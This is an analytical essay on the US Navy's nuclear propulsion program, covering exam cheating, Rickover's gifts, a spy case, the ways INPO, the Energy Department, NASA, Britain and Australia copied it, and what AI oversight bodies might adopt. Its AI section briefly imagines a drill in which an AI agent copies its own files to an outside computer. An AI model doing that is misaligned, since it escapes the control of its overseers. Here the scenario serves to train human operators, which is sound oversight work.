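The inspectors, the field office and the training command all missed the cheating for seven years. It ended because one person refused to take part and believed that his superiors would act. That is some evidence for the program's teaching on personal responsibility, but it is stronger evidence against relying on written exams, because a shared answer key produces the good scores that inspectors hope to see. The sailors had usually also passed oral exams and worked under observation, so they were probably more competent than people who had cheated their way through a course with no practical part.

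The program has also been slow to notice physical faults. In 2008 the Navy announced that the submarine *Houston* had been leaking traces of radioactivity from a valve for about two years, during visits to Hawaii, Guam and Japan. Maintenance workers found the leak in dry dock. The total was under half a millionth of a curie, about one four-thousandth of the 0.002 curie that the program gives as its annual ceiling. The leak did no harm, but tests and inspections over those two years had not found it.

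### Gifts to Rickover, and a spy at headquarters

Rickover demanded complete honesty from others, but he accepted gifts from a contractor he supervised. A Navy board found in 1985 that General Dynamics, which owned the Electric Boat shipyard, had given him $67,628 worth of goods and services between 1961 and 1977, including jewellery for his wife. John Lehman, the Navy secretary who had pushed him into retirement, sent him a letter of censure and fined the company ten times the amount. Rickover said the gifts had never affected his decisions, and his bitter fight with the same shipyard in the 1970s over its claims for extra payment supports him.

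Still, the gifts went on for 16 years without anyone in his organisation stopping them. The story came out through Takis Veliotis, a former head of the shipyard who had fled to Greece to escape charges of taking kickbacks. About forty people reported directly to Rickover, and he encouraged them to bring him bad news, but nobody had an equivalent duty to report bad news about him.

Jonathan Toebbe was a Navy nuclear engineer assigned to Naval Reactors. In 2020 he wrote to a foreign government, which news reports identified as Brazil, and offered to sell it secrets of the Virginia-class reactor. He claimed he had smuggled the documents out over several years, a few pages at a time. The foreign government gave his letter to the FBI, whose agents posed as buyers and arrested him in October 2021. A court sentenced him to more than 19 years in prison.

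He had presumably passed the same interviews as every other headquarters engineer, and his colleagues had worked beside him for years without noticing. The interviewers look for intelligence, candour and commitment, but a dishonest person can fake candour and commitment. The program's security checks also missed him.

The program's suppliers and shipyards raise a similar problem, because inspectors sign for work that other people do. In September 2024 Newport News, which builds all the Navy's aircraft carriers, reported that it had found some of its welders knowingly departing from required procedures on submarines and carriers. The Navy later said the ships were safe to operate. A worse case occurred at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, where a metallurgist falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls from 1985 until a colleague noticed in 2017. Naval Reactors does not control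 hull castings, but the case shows how long false results can go unnoticed when the customer trusts the supplier's paperwork.

### Overwork and mental health

Rickover treated long hours as normal. Beach writes in his foreword to Duncan's history that most of Rickover's punishments amounted to unpaid overtime spent fixing whatever had gone wrong. Students at the Charleston prototype still work nearly 60 hours a week, on rotating shifts. For decades submarine crews lived on an 18-hour day, with six hours on watch and twelve for maintenance, study, meals and sleep, so their working hours kept shifting relative to the body's 24-hour rhythm. The submarine force began changing to a 24-hour day only in about 2014.

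Tired people make more mistakes and have a stronger reason to copy an answer or invent a reading, so workload probably played a part in the cheating cases. But it is at most part of the explanation, because plenty of equally tired crews have kept honest logs.

There is much more concern about suicide than evidence about it. In April 2022 three sailors assigned to the carrier *George Washington* died by suicide within a week. The ship was nearly five years into a refuelling and overhaul at Newport News that the Navy had planned to finish in four, and some of the crew were living aboard amid the construction. The Navy found no direct connection between the three deaths, but its investigators criticised living conditions during long overhauls. None of the three worked in the reactor department. Their deaths are better evidence about life in a shipyard than about the pressure of nuclear work,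 although carriers spend so long there partly because they need refuelling.

The Navy does not appear to publish a suicide rate for its nuclear-trained sailors, and a single year's figure would not reveal much. If there are about 20,000 of them and their rate matched the Navy's recent figure of roughly 20 per 100,000, about four would die by suicide each year. At twice that rate, about eight would, but even at the normal rate chance alone would produce eight or more deaths about one year in twenty. Over five years, the expected totals would be 20 deaths and 40, a difference that chance could hardly explain. The Navy must already hold the records needed for that comparison.

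## What happened when other organisations copied the program?

Rickover doubted that anyone could copy only parts of his program, because he thought each part depended on the others. Organisations have tried anyway, usually after an accident. The American nuclear power industry, the Department of Energy and NASA each borrowed some of the program's practices. Britain and Australia wanted its reactors as well as its practices.

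The program's technology spread first. According to Bovey's *S&T in the Naval Reactors Program, 1949-1959*, Naval Reactors sponsored handbooks on reactor materials, shielding and physics that became the foundation of the nuclear industry. In 1950 it started a reactor school with the Oak Ridge laboratory, which eventually supplied hundreds of engineers to the power industry. Through these and the Shippingport plant, power companies got the Navy's type of reactor, its reference books and some of its people, but not its organisation. Few of them thought they needed a similar one until 1979.

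### Power stations after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, and water escaped from a reactor's cooling loop. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut them back because an instrument reading led them to believe that the loop held too much water, and about half the core melted.

All four operators on duty when the Three Mile Island accident began had served in the nuclear Navy. They had learned never to let the pressuriser fill up, since this tank normally holds a cushion of steam that absorbs changes in pressure. During the accident, its water level rose while the rest of the loop lost water, and nobody had trained them to recognise that combination. Power companies had been hiring the program's graduates for years, but those graduates could make a disastrous mistake when they worked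 on a different plant without the program's engineers and examiners to support them.

Congress asked Rickover what the industry could learn from him. In testimony to a House subcommittee that May, he stressed training and direct control by operators. NASA's team later cited a second paper, from that August, in which he compared naval and commercial plants. He controlled every naval reactor from design to disposal, while dozens of companies owned the civilian ones and bought them from four competing manufacturers. Civilian reactors were also many times more powerful and relied much more on automatic safety equipment.

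President Carter, who had worked for Rickover as a young officer, appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The commission reported in October 1979 and blamed people and organisations more than equipment. It wanted the industry to set its own safety standards, have independent evaluators check them, and give operators accredited training. It also proposed replacing the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with a single administrator, which would have brought the regulator a little closer to Rickover's idea of responsibility. Carter instead kept the five commissioners and strengthened the chairman's powers.

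The power companies had already begun to plan the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which opened in Atlanta in December 1979. Its first president was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*. Zack Pate, a former submariner who had worked on Rickover's staff, ran it from 1984 to 1998.

INPO copied the program's practice of sending outsiders to watch people work. About every two years, a team visits each power station, observes the operators, interviews staff and gives the station a rating. This resembles the Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board's visits to ships, except that many team members are on loan from other power companies. INPO also collects reports of faults and circulates the lessons. In 1985 it set up a national training academy, whose accrediting board can put a station's training courses on probation.

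INPO lacks most of the naval program's authority. It cannot choose operators, approve designs or order a station to shut down. Power companies train their operators mainly on simulators, which since the late 1980s have generally had to match the company's own control room. Civilian trainees therefore practise on a simulation of the plant they will operate, while naval trainees usually practise on a working reactor that differs from the one they will operate at sea.

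In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained how INPO could change the industry with so little power. Every company knew that an accident at any station could ruin them all, so each had a reason to care how the others behaved. INPO kept its ratings from the public but let chief executives see how their stations compared with everyone else's. The industry's jointly owned insurer also required INPO membership and considered the ratings when setting premiums. The companies were used to coal plants, where a breakdown did little harm beyond losing money, and Rees thought the Navy men had given them an attitude closer to that of a profession.

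Rees's best example shows the limits of peer pressure. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner had changed little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the station after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Pate then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board of directors, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO could persuade companies partly because they feared what the regulator might do if persuasion failed.

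Performance certainly improved. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990, 88% in 2000 and over 90% in most years since. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than two a decade later. Workers' radiation doses fell too, from a yearly total of about 790 person-rem per reactor in 1980 to under 100 in recent years. (A person-rem is one person receiving one rem.)

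The timing suggests that INPO contributed more to some of these gains than to others. Shutdowns fell fastest in its first ten years, when its evaluators were pressing companies to reduce them. But output rose most in the 1990s, as states began opening electricity markets to competition. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that competition and consolidated ownership raised reactors' output by about 10%. Some poor performers also closed, which raised the average.

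Regulation by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the most serious rival explanation. After the accident, the Commission demanded better control rooms, new emergency procedures and more technical staff on each shift, and it already had inspectors based at power stations. Every company that ran a reactor joined INPO, so no American station had the new regulations without the evaluators. Comparing American stations with foreign ones doesn't help much, because operators elsewhere founded a similar body in 1989, after Chernobyl.

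Both systems missed a serious fault at the Davis-Besse station in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The acid had been corroding the lid for years, while INPO's evaluators and the commission's inspectors continued to visit the plant. The company had postponed the inspection that would have found the damage.

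### The Department of Energy

Naval Reactors was already part of the Department of Energy, and one of the department's predecessors, the Atomic Energy Commission, had tried to copy it. From 1964 to 1973 Milton Shaw, a former member of Rickover's staff, ran the commission's reactor development and applied Naval Reactors' methods to the breeder reactor, a civilian design that would make more nuclear fuel than it used. Bovey writes that the breeder program followed the Naval Reactors approach with more formality than Naval Reactors had in its early days.

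Under that approach, headquarters was supposed to choose what a laboratory worked on but not tell it how to do the work. Bovey describes a breeder director fighting to get a talented academic to drop an interesting problem with no likely use and work on the heat exchangers, which were failing. Many laboratory scientists resented such control. Carter moved to end the breeder effort in 1977 because he feared the spread of nuclear weapons, so its failure is weak evidence about how well it was managed.

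James Watkins, a retired admiral and nuclear submariner who had worked for Rickover at Naval Reactors, ran the Department of Energy from 1989 to 1993. He sent inspectors to the nuclear weapons plants, where they found thousands of safety and environmental problems. But the contractors still knew far more about the plants than the department did, and Watkins could not train a new generation of engineers in four years.

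In June 1993 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board told the department that its most serious safety problem was its difficulty attracting and keeping technically qualified staff. Krahn, who then worked for the board, offered Naval Reactors as a model. He contrasted that office's technical direction with the department's "management oversight" of its contractors.

Krahn knew that many people at the department thought the two organisations too different to compare. He replied that companies often learn from firms in other industries, and that Rickover had built the Navy's own system over years, partly from existing Navy schemes such as university scholarships. Krahn admitted that the department's engineers seldom had to make decisions as quickly as a crew at sea, but they did review safety and answer contractors' technical questions, so they needed to be good enough to judge the answers.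 He wanted the department to raise its standards, make the changes permanent, and turn headquarters posts into prestigious jobs that good engineers would want to keep. He did not insist on the same interviews or courses.

He also described an arrangement the department could not easily adopt. Naval Reactors gave most of its big contracts to the same companies without competition, after hard bargaining. It warned the companies early about cuts so they could keep their experts, and they rarely made major staff changes without discussing them with Naval Reactors first. In the 1990s the department was moving the other way, opening more of its contracts to competition.

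The department did adopt a good deal of the program. It required staff in safety jobs to qualify against written standards for their field, with exams and practical tests. It also strengthened its corps of facility representatives, engineers who watch daily operations at each site much as Naval Reactors' field representatives do. Congress let it hire up to 200 technical specialists outside the usual civil service rules. The board was satisfied enough to close its recommendation in 1999.

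The department left out the parts of the Navy's system that made its qualifications effective. No single expert approved everyone who entered. Facility representatives reported to local managers, with no equivalent of the Navy's director above them. Contractors and site offices still made most safety decisions, and energy secretaries changed with each administration. The department measured its progress largely by tracking vacancies and the share of staff who had qualified. These figures could show that people had passed the exams, but not that they made better decisions.

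By 2004 the board was worried again. It warned that the department was delegating too much responsibility for safety without enough technical capability at the centre, and cited the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* and the hole at Davis-Besse. The department responded by creating central technical authorities to oversee nuclear safety requirements.

Ten years later a drum of radioactive waste burst in the department's underground repository in New Mexico. Workers at the Los Alamos laboratory had packed it with a wheat-based cat litter that reacted with the waste. The release slightly contaminated about 20 people and closed the repository for nearly three years. Investigators criticised the department's oversight as well as its contractors. As with the changed procedures Crawford had described at the Pantex weapons plant nearly twenty years earlier, people altered a hazardous process and nobody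 who understood the consequences stopped them. One accident cannot prove that the reforms achieved nothing, but it is hard to find a measure of safety that clearly improved because of them.

### NASA

NASA started studying the submarine force in August 2002. Its team spent the first months on SUBSAFE, the Navy's certification scheme for watertight parts, and held its first detailed meeting at Naval Reactors on 30 January 2003. Two days later the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up during re-entry, killing all seven astronauts.

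The team stopped work until mid-April and reported in July. Its six suggestions included stronger engineering departments, a bigger role for independent technical experts in safety decisions, and more open discussion of disagreements.

The Columbia accident board, chaired by the retired admiral Harold Gehman, reported in August 2003. A piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and punched a hole in the wing. Engineers had asked for satellite photographs of the damage, and managers had turned them down. The board thought NASA had wrongly made engineers prove that the shuttle was in danger, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

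The board used three organisations as models: Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the US Air Force. It praised Naval Reactors for getting information to people at every level, training repeatedly on past accidents, seeking out minority opinions, preserving knowledge and analysing worst cases. It also noted the director's long term of office, which contrasted with NASA's frequent changes of leadership and organisation.

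Its main organisational recommendation was an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every request to depart from them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

The director of Naval Reactors is responsible for both building a reactor on time and making it safe. NASA's team had reported that the Navy office holds "total programmatic and safety responsibility" and sees no need for a separate safety department. The board's design was closer to the rest of the Navy's submarine organisation, where the engineers who control technical standards are separate from the managers who buy the ships.

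NASA had a sensible reason for the change. Naval Reactors can combine the two responsibilities because its managers are experts who stay for decades and the law protects its director. A NASA program manager had a launch schedule, a fixed budget and less protection, so separating the technical decision was a way to get some of the same independence without rebuilding the whole agency.

NASA set up the authority in late 2004 and early 2005 under its chief engineer. It gave named specialists warrants to make technical decisions in their own fields, an idea it took from the Navy's ship-engineering command. In 2006 the next administrator, Michael Griffin, routed technical authority through NASA's field centres, where most of the engineers worked, but kept it separate from the project managers. Engineers who disagreed with a decision could appeal as far as the administrator.

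The arrangement soon faced a test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to recommend launching the shuttle *Discovery* because they were worried about foam on one part of the tank. Griffin heard them out and decided to launch. Neither man appealed further, because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if foam had damaged the shuttle. The flight was safe. Their objections were handled much like a written dissent at Naval Reactors, though a critic could fairly reply that the shuttle flew even though both officials responsible for saying no had done so.

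Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a computer model to review the original design in 2005. In some simulations the authority stayed strong because good decisions earned it respect, which attracted good engineers. In others it weakened after early success made managers less worried about safety. The team advised NASA to watch for early signs of decline, since accident rates would reveal it too late.

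The flight record is too short to settle the matter. The shuttle flew 22 more missions before it retired in 2011, all without losing a crew. It had previously lost two in 113 flights. If the risk had stayed at that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been:

(1 − 2/113)²² ≈ 0.68

So even if nothing had changed, NASA would have had about a two-in-three chance of the same result. It had also redesigned parts of the tank and begun inspecting each shuttle in orbit, which probably reduced the risk directly.

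A decision from August 2024 is better evidence about NASA's culture. Thrusters had failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried two astronauts to the space station. Boeing thought the capsule could bring them home safely, but NASA's managers and technical authorities agreed to send it back empty. The astronauts waited until March 2025 to return in another company's capsule. Officials mentioned *Challenger* and *Columbia* in explaining the choice. Starliner landed safely, so the officials may have been overcautious, but they had asked Boeing to show that the capsule was safe. However, NASA had approved the launch that June without fully understanding thruster faults on earlier flights.

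### Britain

Allied navies ran the same kind of reactor for the same purpose, so they could copy the program's technology, which the other organisations could not. In July 1958 Britain and the United States signed an agreement that allowed the sale of one complete submarine reactor plant, with its fuel. Westinghouse supplied it to Rolls-Royce, and the Royal Navy put it in HMS *Dreadnought*, which entered service in 1963. Because Britain could buy only one plant, its engineers had to study the American one and then design their own, which first went to sea in HMS *Valiant* in 1966.

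Britain copied the mixture of theory and practice. Its navy taught reactor physics at the naval college in Greenwich, where it kept a small research reactor. It also built a full-scale prototype reactor at Dounreay in the north of Scotland, and crews still had to qualify again on their own submarines. The theory courses later moved to HMS *Sultan*, a training base at Gosport.

The Royal Navy did not copy the way the US Navy chooses submarine captains. Almost every American submarine officer qualifies on the reactor, and captains have usually run an engine room. The Royal Navy keeps engineers in a separate branch. Its captains come from the warfare side and rely on an engineer officer who has spent years on the plant. This gives future captains more time to learn tactics and navigation, but they may know much less about the reactor than the engineer advising them. Britain also has no equivalent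 of the American program's director, who has control by law for eight years. Several different people design, operate and regulate British naval reactors.

The Royal Navy has never lost a nuclear submarine or, as far as outsiders know, had a reactor accident. It has had some worrying faults, though. In 2000 HMS *Tireless* spent almost a year in Gibraltar with a cracked pipe in its reactor cooling system, and the navy had to inspect the rest of its attack submarines for the same flaw. In 2012 operators of the prototype reactor in Scotland detected a tiny breach in its fuel cladding, which the government did not announce until 2014. Britain has had far fewer reactors than the United States, so its lack of known accidents is even weaker statistical evidence than the American record.

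Britain has struggled to keep enough skilled people for a small fleet. It let its submarine design teams shrink after the *Vanguard* class in the 1990s, and the next class, the *Astute*, ran years late. From 2003 it had to bring in engineers from Electric Boat, the American submarine builder. The Ministry of Defence's nuclear safety regulator has repeatedly named the shortage of qualified people as a leading risk. The prototype reactor in Scotland shut down in 2015, so British trainees now practise on simulators and do their live reactor work at sea. The US program's 96 reactors can support two laboratories, live training plants and a steady supply of instructors, but Britain's fleet of about ten submarines can barely support one laboratory, one training plant and enough instructors.

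### Australians in American schools

Australia is trying to copy more of the program. Under the AUKUS pact with Britain and the United States, it plans to buy Virginia-class submarines from the early 2030s and then build a new class designed with Britain. It has never operated a nuclear ship or a nuclear power station, so it is sending its sailors through the American schools.

Three Australian officers entered Nuclear Power School in November 2022 and graduated the following July, according to Leonard's *Royal Australian Navy officers graduate US Navy Nuclear Power School* (2023). The first enlisted sailors started in October 2023, and seven of them finished the classroom course a year later, according to the U.S. Navy. Eight sailors and five officers completed prototype training in Charleston in April 2025 (Australian Submarine Agency's *Royal Australian Navy Celebrates AUKUS Milestone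 at NPTU in Charleston*, 2025). The enlisted group studied alongside Americans and took about 18 months, within the normal range for Americans, so Australia does not appear to have received an easier or shorter version of the training.

The numbers have grown quickly:

| Date | Australian naval personnel |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 65 in training in the United States |
| October 2025 | more than 170 had undertaken US training, about 65 had completed it and were at sea |
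| February 2026 | about 70 serving in Virginia-class submarines |
| June 2026 | more than 200 in the United States, in training or other postings |

The first figure comes from the Australian Submarine Agency's *ASA FOI 008 2425 Document for Release* (2024) and the last from the Australian Defence Ministers' *AUKUS partners take next steps towards Submarine Rotational Force-West* (2026). The others come from statements to the Australian Senate by the agency's head, Vice Admiral Jonathan Mead (Mead 2025 and Mead 2026, both in *Director-General ASA*). The rows count slightly different things, and not everyone in them is a reactor operator, because a submarine also needs sonar operators, cooks and others.

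Mead told senators that a Virginia-class submarine needs about 134 people and that Australia already had around half a crew. He expected to have 400 trained by 2030. That is almost exactly enough to crew three submarines, with nobody left to teach, work ashore or replace those who quit. Australia expects its first submarine a couple of years after 2030, so it will not need three crews at once. But it will need well over 400 people to keep three submarines running for long.

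The Australians are learning their jobs as members of American crews. The Nightly's *Australian naval personnel on board US subs instructed to comply* describes a 2024 directive from the chief of the Australian navy that requires them to follow American commanders' directions but does not formally place them under American command. An Australian senator has asked what this meant for those aboard when an American submarine sank an Iranian warship in 2026. The article also repeats a Defence Department claim that one in ten crew members on American attack submarines is Australian. The force has thousands of sailors, so this cannot be true of all of it, and the claim perhaps refers to the boats that carry Australians.

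Sixty years after it bought an American reactor, Britain has enough expertise of its own to help train Australian officers. Three of them finished nine months of training at HMS *Sultan* in July 2024 and went on to serve in Astute-class submarines (Royal Navy, 2024).

Australia's shore organisation is much less mature than its training arrangements. The government created the Australian Submarine Agency in July 2023 to acquire, build, maintain and dispose of the submarines, a remit that covers the reactor's whole life much as Naval Reactors' does. But the navy will operate the submarines, and parliament has set up a separate safety regulator. The agency had about 1,050 people at the end of 2025, including 134 contractors, according to its *ASA FOI 019 2526 Documents for Release* (2026). The agency described its culture as "still evolving". It was listing the skills each nuclear job needs,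 sending staff to work with its partners, and paying Naval Reactors for help.

It also loses people quickly. Its separation rate was 16.7% in April 2026, though it had been falling for seven months (Australian Submarine Agency's *ASA FOI 022 2526 Document for Release*, 2026). If that is a yearly rate and it stays the same, only 40% of today's staff will still be there in five years:

(1 − 0.167)⁵ ≈ 0.40

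Rickover's hundred most senior people had stayed an average of 15 years. An agency that loses one person in six each year can write good procedures, but few of its engineers will still be there to answer for their decisions when the submarines arrive. The comparison is a little unfair, because Naval Reactors was more than thirty years old by then and new agencies often lose many of their early recruits.

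The shipyards face the same task. More than 220 Australian industry workers were at the Pearl Harbor yard in June 2026, and just over ten had come home since the previous December to use what they had learned. Mead said they were mostly new recruits rather than people taken from Australia's existing diesel submarines. The first simulators for the Virginia class reached HMAS *Stirling*, the submarine base in Western Australia, in November 2026, according to Singsit's *Australia receives first Virginia-class submarine simulators at Stirling* (2026).

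Australia will avoid designing and refuelling reactor cores, which is some of the program's hardest work, because it will receive reactors already fuelled for the life of the ship. It has no civilian nuclear power stations to compete for its operators, although its mining companies pay technicians very well. Its weak point is likely to be crew numbers. The navy could crew only about half of its six diesel submarines in the late 2000s, and a nuclear submarine needs more than twice as many people.

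### Which features travelled

Other organisations most easily copied exams, qualification standards, outside inspections and the reporting of small faults, because they could add any of these without taking power from the people who already had it. No organisation outside the allied navies has adopted training on a live reactor, and Britain has given up its own prototype reactor. None of the organisations required its head to interview every entrant.

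Other organisations had the least success copying the director's authority. The power companies would not give up control of their own reactors, the Department of Energy would not take technical decisions back from its contractors, and NASA's program managers kept their budgets. Each therefore tried to get the benefit of expert authority by other means, such as ratings circulated among chief executives or a separate right of appeal for engineers. INPO's version probably worked best. It had an unusually long-serving leader in Pate, its member companies all used similar technology, and they knew that an accident at one station would hurt the others.

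INPO also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A power company that ignored INPO could lose its operating licence, as Peach Bottom's owner nearly did. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board could only make recommendations to the Department of Energy, which largely regulated itself. Both INPO and the department introduced qualification programs and resident or visiting inspectors, but improvement was clearer at the power companies, where an outside regulator could shut a plant down. The two cases differ in other ways, though, including the age of the facilities and the variety of the work.

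Rickover's warning that the parts of his system only work together looks too strong. American nuclear power stations became much safer and more reliable with perhaps half of it, even if other causes deserve some of the credit. But the people who copied him usually dropped the parts they found most painful, so they had exams or inspections but nobody with the standing to act on a bad result.

The allied navies kept more of the system because they could learn as apprentices. A sailor who trains in Charleston and then serves in an American engine room picks up habits that nobody has managed to describe in a benchmarking report. Copying this way takes at least ten years and requires an existing program to learn from and a government willing to share its secrets. The copier also remains dependent on the original until it has enough experienced people to train the next generation itself. Britain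 reached that stage in the 1960s and has struggled to stay there since.

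## Which features could an AI oversight body copy?

Britain and Australia could send people to learn from crews who already ran the same kind of reactor. An AI oversight body, meaning a public or industry organisation that tests, licenses, inspects or runs advanced AI systems for safety, has no experienced counterpart to learn from, because the oldest government bodies in the field are about three years old. Its staff would have to copy the naval program from written descriptions and adapt it to a very different technology.

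### Today's bodies and the 2026 proposals

The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Britain's science and technology department, DSIT, reported that by spring 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 models and had over 100 technical staff. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that staff other than senior leaders earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000) and that many turned down private offers worth millions. The institute cannot order a company to do anything, and companies don't tell it how they trained their models.

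The American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which also counts a government loan, reports that the British body has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

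The US centre has had three heads since April 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the director of NIST now fills in. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained about both departures in a letter to the Commerce Department. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials, and by November the centre's staff were reporting informally to a White House office.

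The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers of the three. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, and it hired many of its technical specialists on temporary contracts, which EU staff rules limit to six years. Naval Reactors, by contrast, offers its best engineers a permanent post after five years.

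In 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies proposed new regulators. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, prefers something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that makes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested an international body modelled on nuclear governance. Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared the three proposals on the podcast *Lawfare Daily*.

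In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was leaning towards the FINRA model. Work on an executive order has since stopped, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In October the administration gave a task force under the director of national intelligence 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026).

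Writers who cite Rickover when discussing AI mostly treat him as a model for how to build it. Yang's *Rickover's Lessons* uses him to explain how a government can hire experts and push companies to produce a new technology quickly. *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, written by two naval officers for War on the Rocks, calls for one officer with similar authority to develop AI weapons for the fleet. The officers also want sailors to learn enough theory not to trust algorithms blindly, which is closer to oversight. But both articles praise Rickover for getting the *Nautilus* to sea so quickly, whereas an overseer may have to slow a project down.

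How much of the naval program an AI body could copy depends on what the body does. An outside regulator of the kind Amodei and Hassabis propose would test or inspect systems that private companies build, while a government AI project would build and run the systems itself. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, sets out safeguards for such a project in the US but does not recommend starting one.

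### Practices any body could adopt

Independent interview reports are the easiest practice to copy. The head of a body with a hundred technical staff could also meet every finalist, since it would hire few people. The body could improve on the Navy's method by asking all candidates the same technical questions and scoring the answers, since structured interviews predict performance much better. For example, interviewers could give a candidate the record of a model failing a dangerous task and ask whether the model lacked the ability or the test was faulty. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says evaluators often have to work this out from hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning.

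A government AI project would have to limit what each person could copy, because interviews would not be enough to protect it from spies. Jonathan Toebbe presumably passed his interviews at Naval Reactors and still tried to sell reactor secrets. A country that bought his documents would have needed years to build anything from them, but a thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, could start running the model almost at once.

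Oral exams suit AI work better than written ones, because a candidate could easily have an AI system write the answers. A new evaluator might explain how a test for hacking ability works, run it on a model under supervision, and then find the fault in a test that colleagues had secretly broken. At a government AI project, the people supervising running systems would be more like reactor operators, so their exams could include casualty drills. An examiner might simulate an AI agent copying its files to an outside computer and watch whether the operator cut its access, shut it down or failed to notice.

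Examiners have to know the right answers, though, and reactor examiners can be much surer of them than AI examiners can. Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at NIST, told Klonick's listeners that an AI regulator would have to "build the ruler and use it both at the same time". An exam could still test whether a candidate reasons carefully and knows how earlier evaluations went wrong. But if the examiners' methods were mistaken, the exam would select people who made the same mistakes.

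An AI body's in-house school could be much smaller than the Navy's. Naval Reactors headquarters, with about 300 engineers, is a closer comparison than the fleet, and working engineers gave most of its lectures. An AI body with 100 to 200 technical staff might teach 20 or 30 newcomers a year. Rickover began with even less. According to Yang, he required each engineer and officer he hired to submit a plan for 854 hours of private study, or 16 hours a week for about a year.

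Several organisations could also share a school. Westinghouse, General Electric, power companies and shipyards all sent students to the reactor school at Oak Ridge alongside Naval Reactors, and it produced about 100 graduates a year. An AI version could teach government evaluators, private auditors and company staff together. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, suggest that companies lend technical experts to help a new body build shared testing tools, and those experts could also teach. A shared school would matter most to the American centre, which Transformer says has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington but very few people, because its best staff would have less time to test models if they had to teach their own recruits.

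Accident seminars need only a well-documented case and someone senior to lead the discussion. American officials could use their own handling of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. The US centre seems to have tested one of the models days before the government restricted them, but Transformer found that advisers close to the president had far more influence on the decision than the centre. A seminar could reconstruct who knew what at each stage, as the Knolls laboratory did with *Challenger*. To cover more than government mistakes, the seminars would need companies to share their own near misses, which they might refuse to do unless a law required it.

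Any oversight body could also record the reasons for its technical decisions, which would most help one that keeps losing its leaders. For example, Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in 2025 companies' safety frameworks required new tests once a model's effective compute (its computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown twofold at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind. An official who inherited one of these numbers without an explanation could not tell whether it came from evidence, caution or the cost of testing. The US centre could keep such records internally even while the administration stops it from publishing reports.

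### Powers that need a law

The head of the US centre has no equivalent of the naval director's eight-year term. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* urges Congress to write the centre into law to protect its mission from political turnover. According to Transformer, a House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would do that and allow the centre up to $20 million a year.

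But the naval director's fixed term would probably not have prevented Burns's removal. The executive order protects a director against a hostile secretary, but presumably not against the president, and the White House removed Burns. Naval directors have been safer because Congress supported the program and the Navy needed its reactors, and copying the fixed term would not give an AI body either of these advantages.

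Courts could strike down stronger protection. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposes that AI companies give their internal safety teams protections like the Federal Reserve's. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and it doesn't depend on Congress for money. Caputo admits that the law has been turning against independent agencies since *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), in which the Supreme Court let presidents dismiss the head of the federal consumer finance agency at will, although Congress had provided a protected five-year term. A single expert director with a long, protected term is the closest AI equivalent of Rickover's successors, but also the arrangement most vulnerable to that ruling.

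The leaders of a FINRA-style body would be more independent of the president because they would not be government officials. For this reason, Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. The legal website Lawfare notes that Congress has used similar bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, raises a constitutional objection. Courts have generally allowed private bodies to enforce federal rules only when a public agency has the final say, so the president could still influence an industry body through the agency that supervised it.

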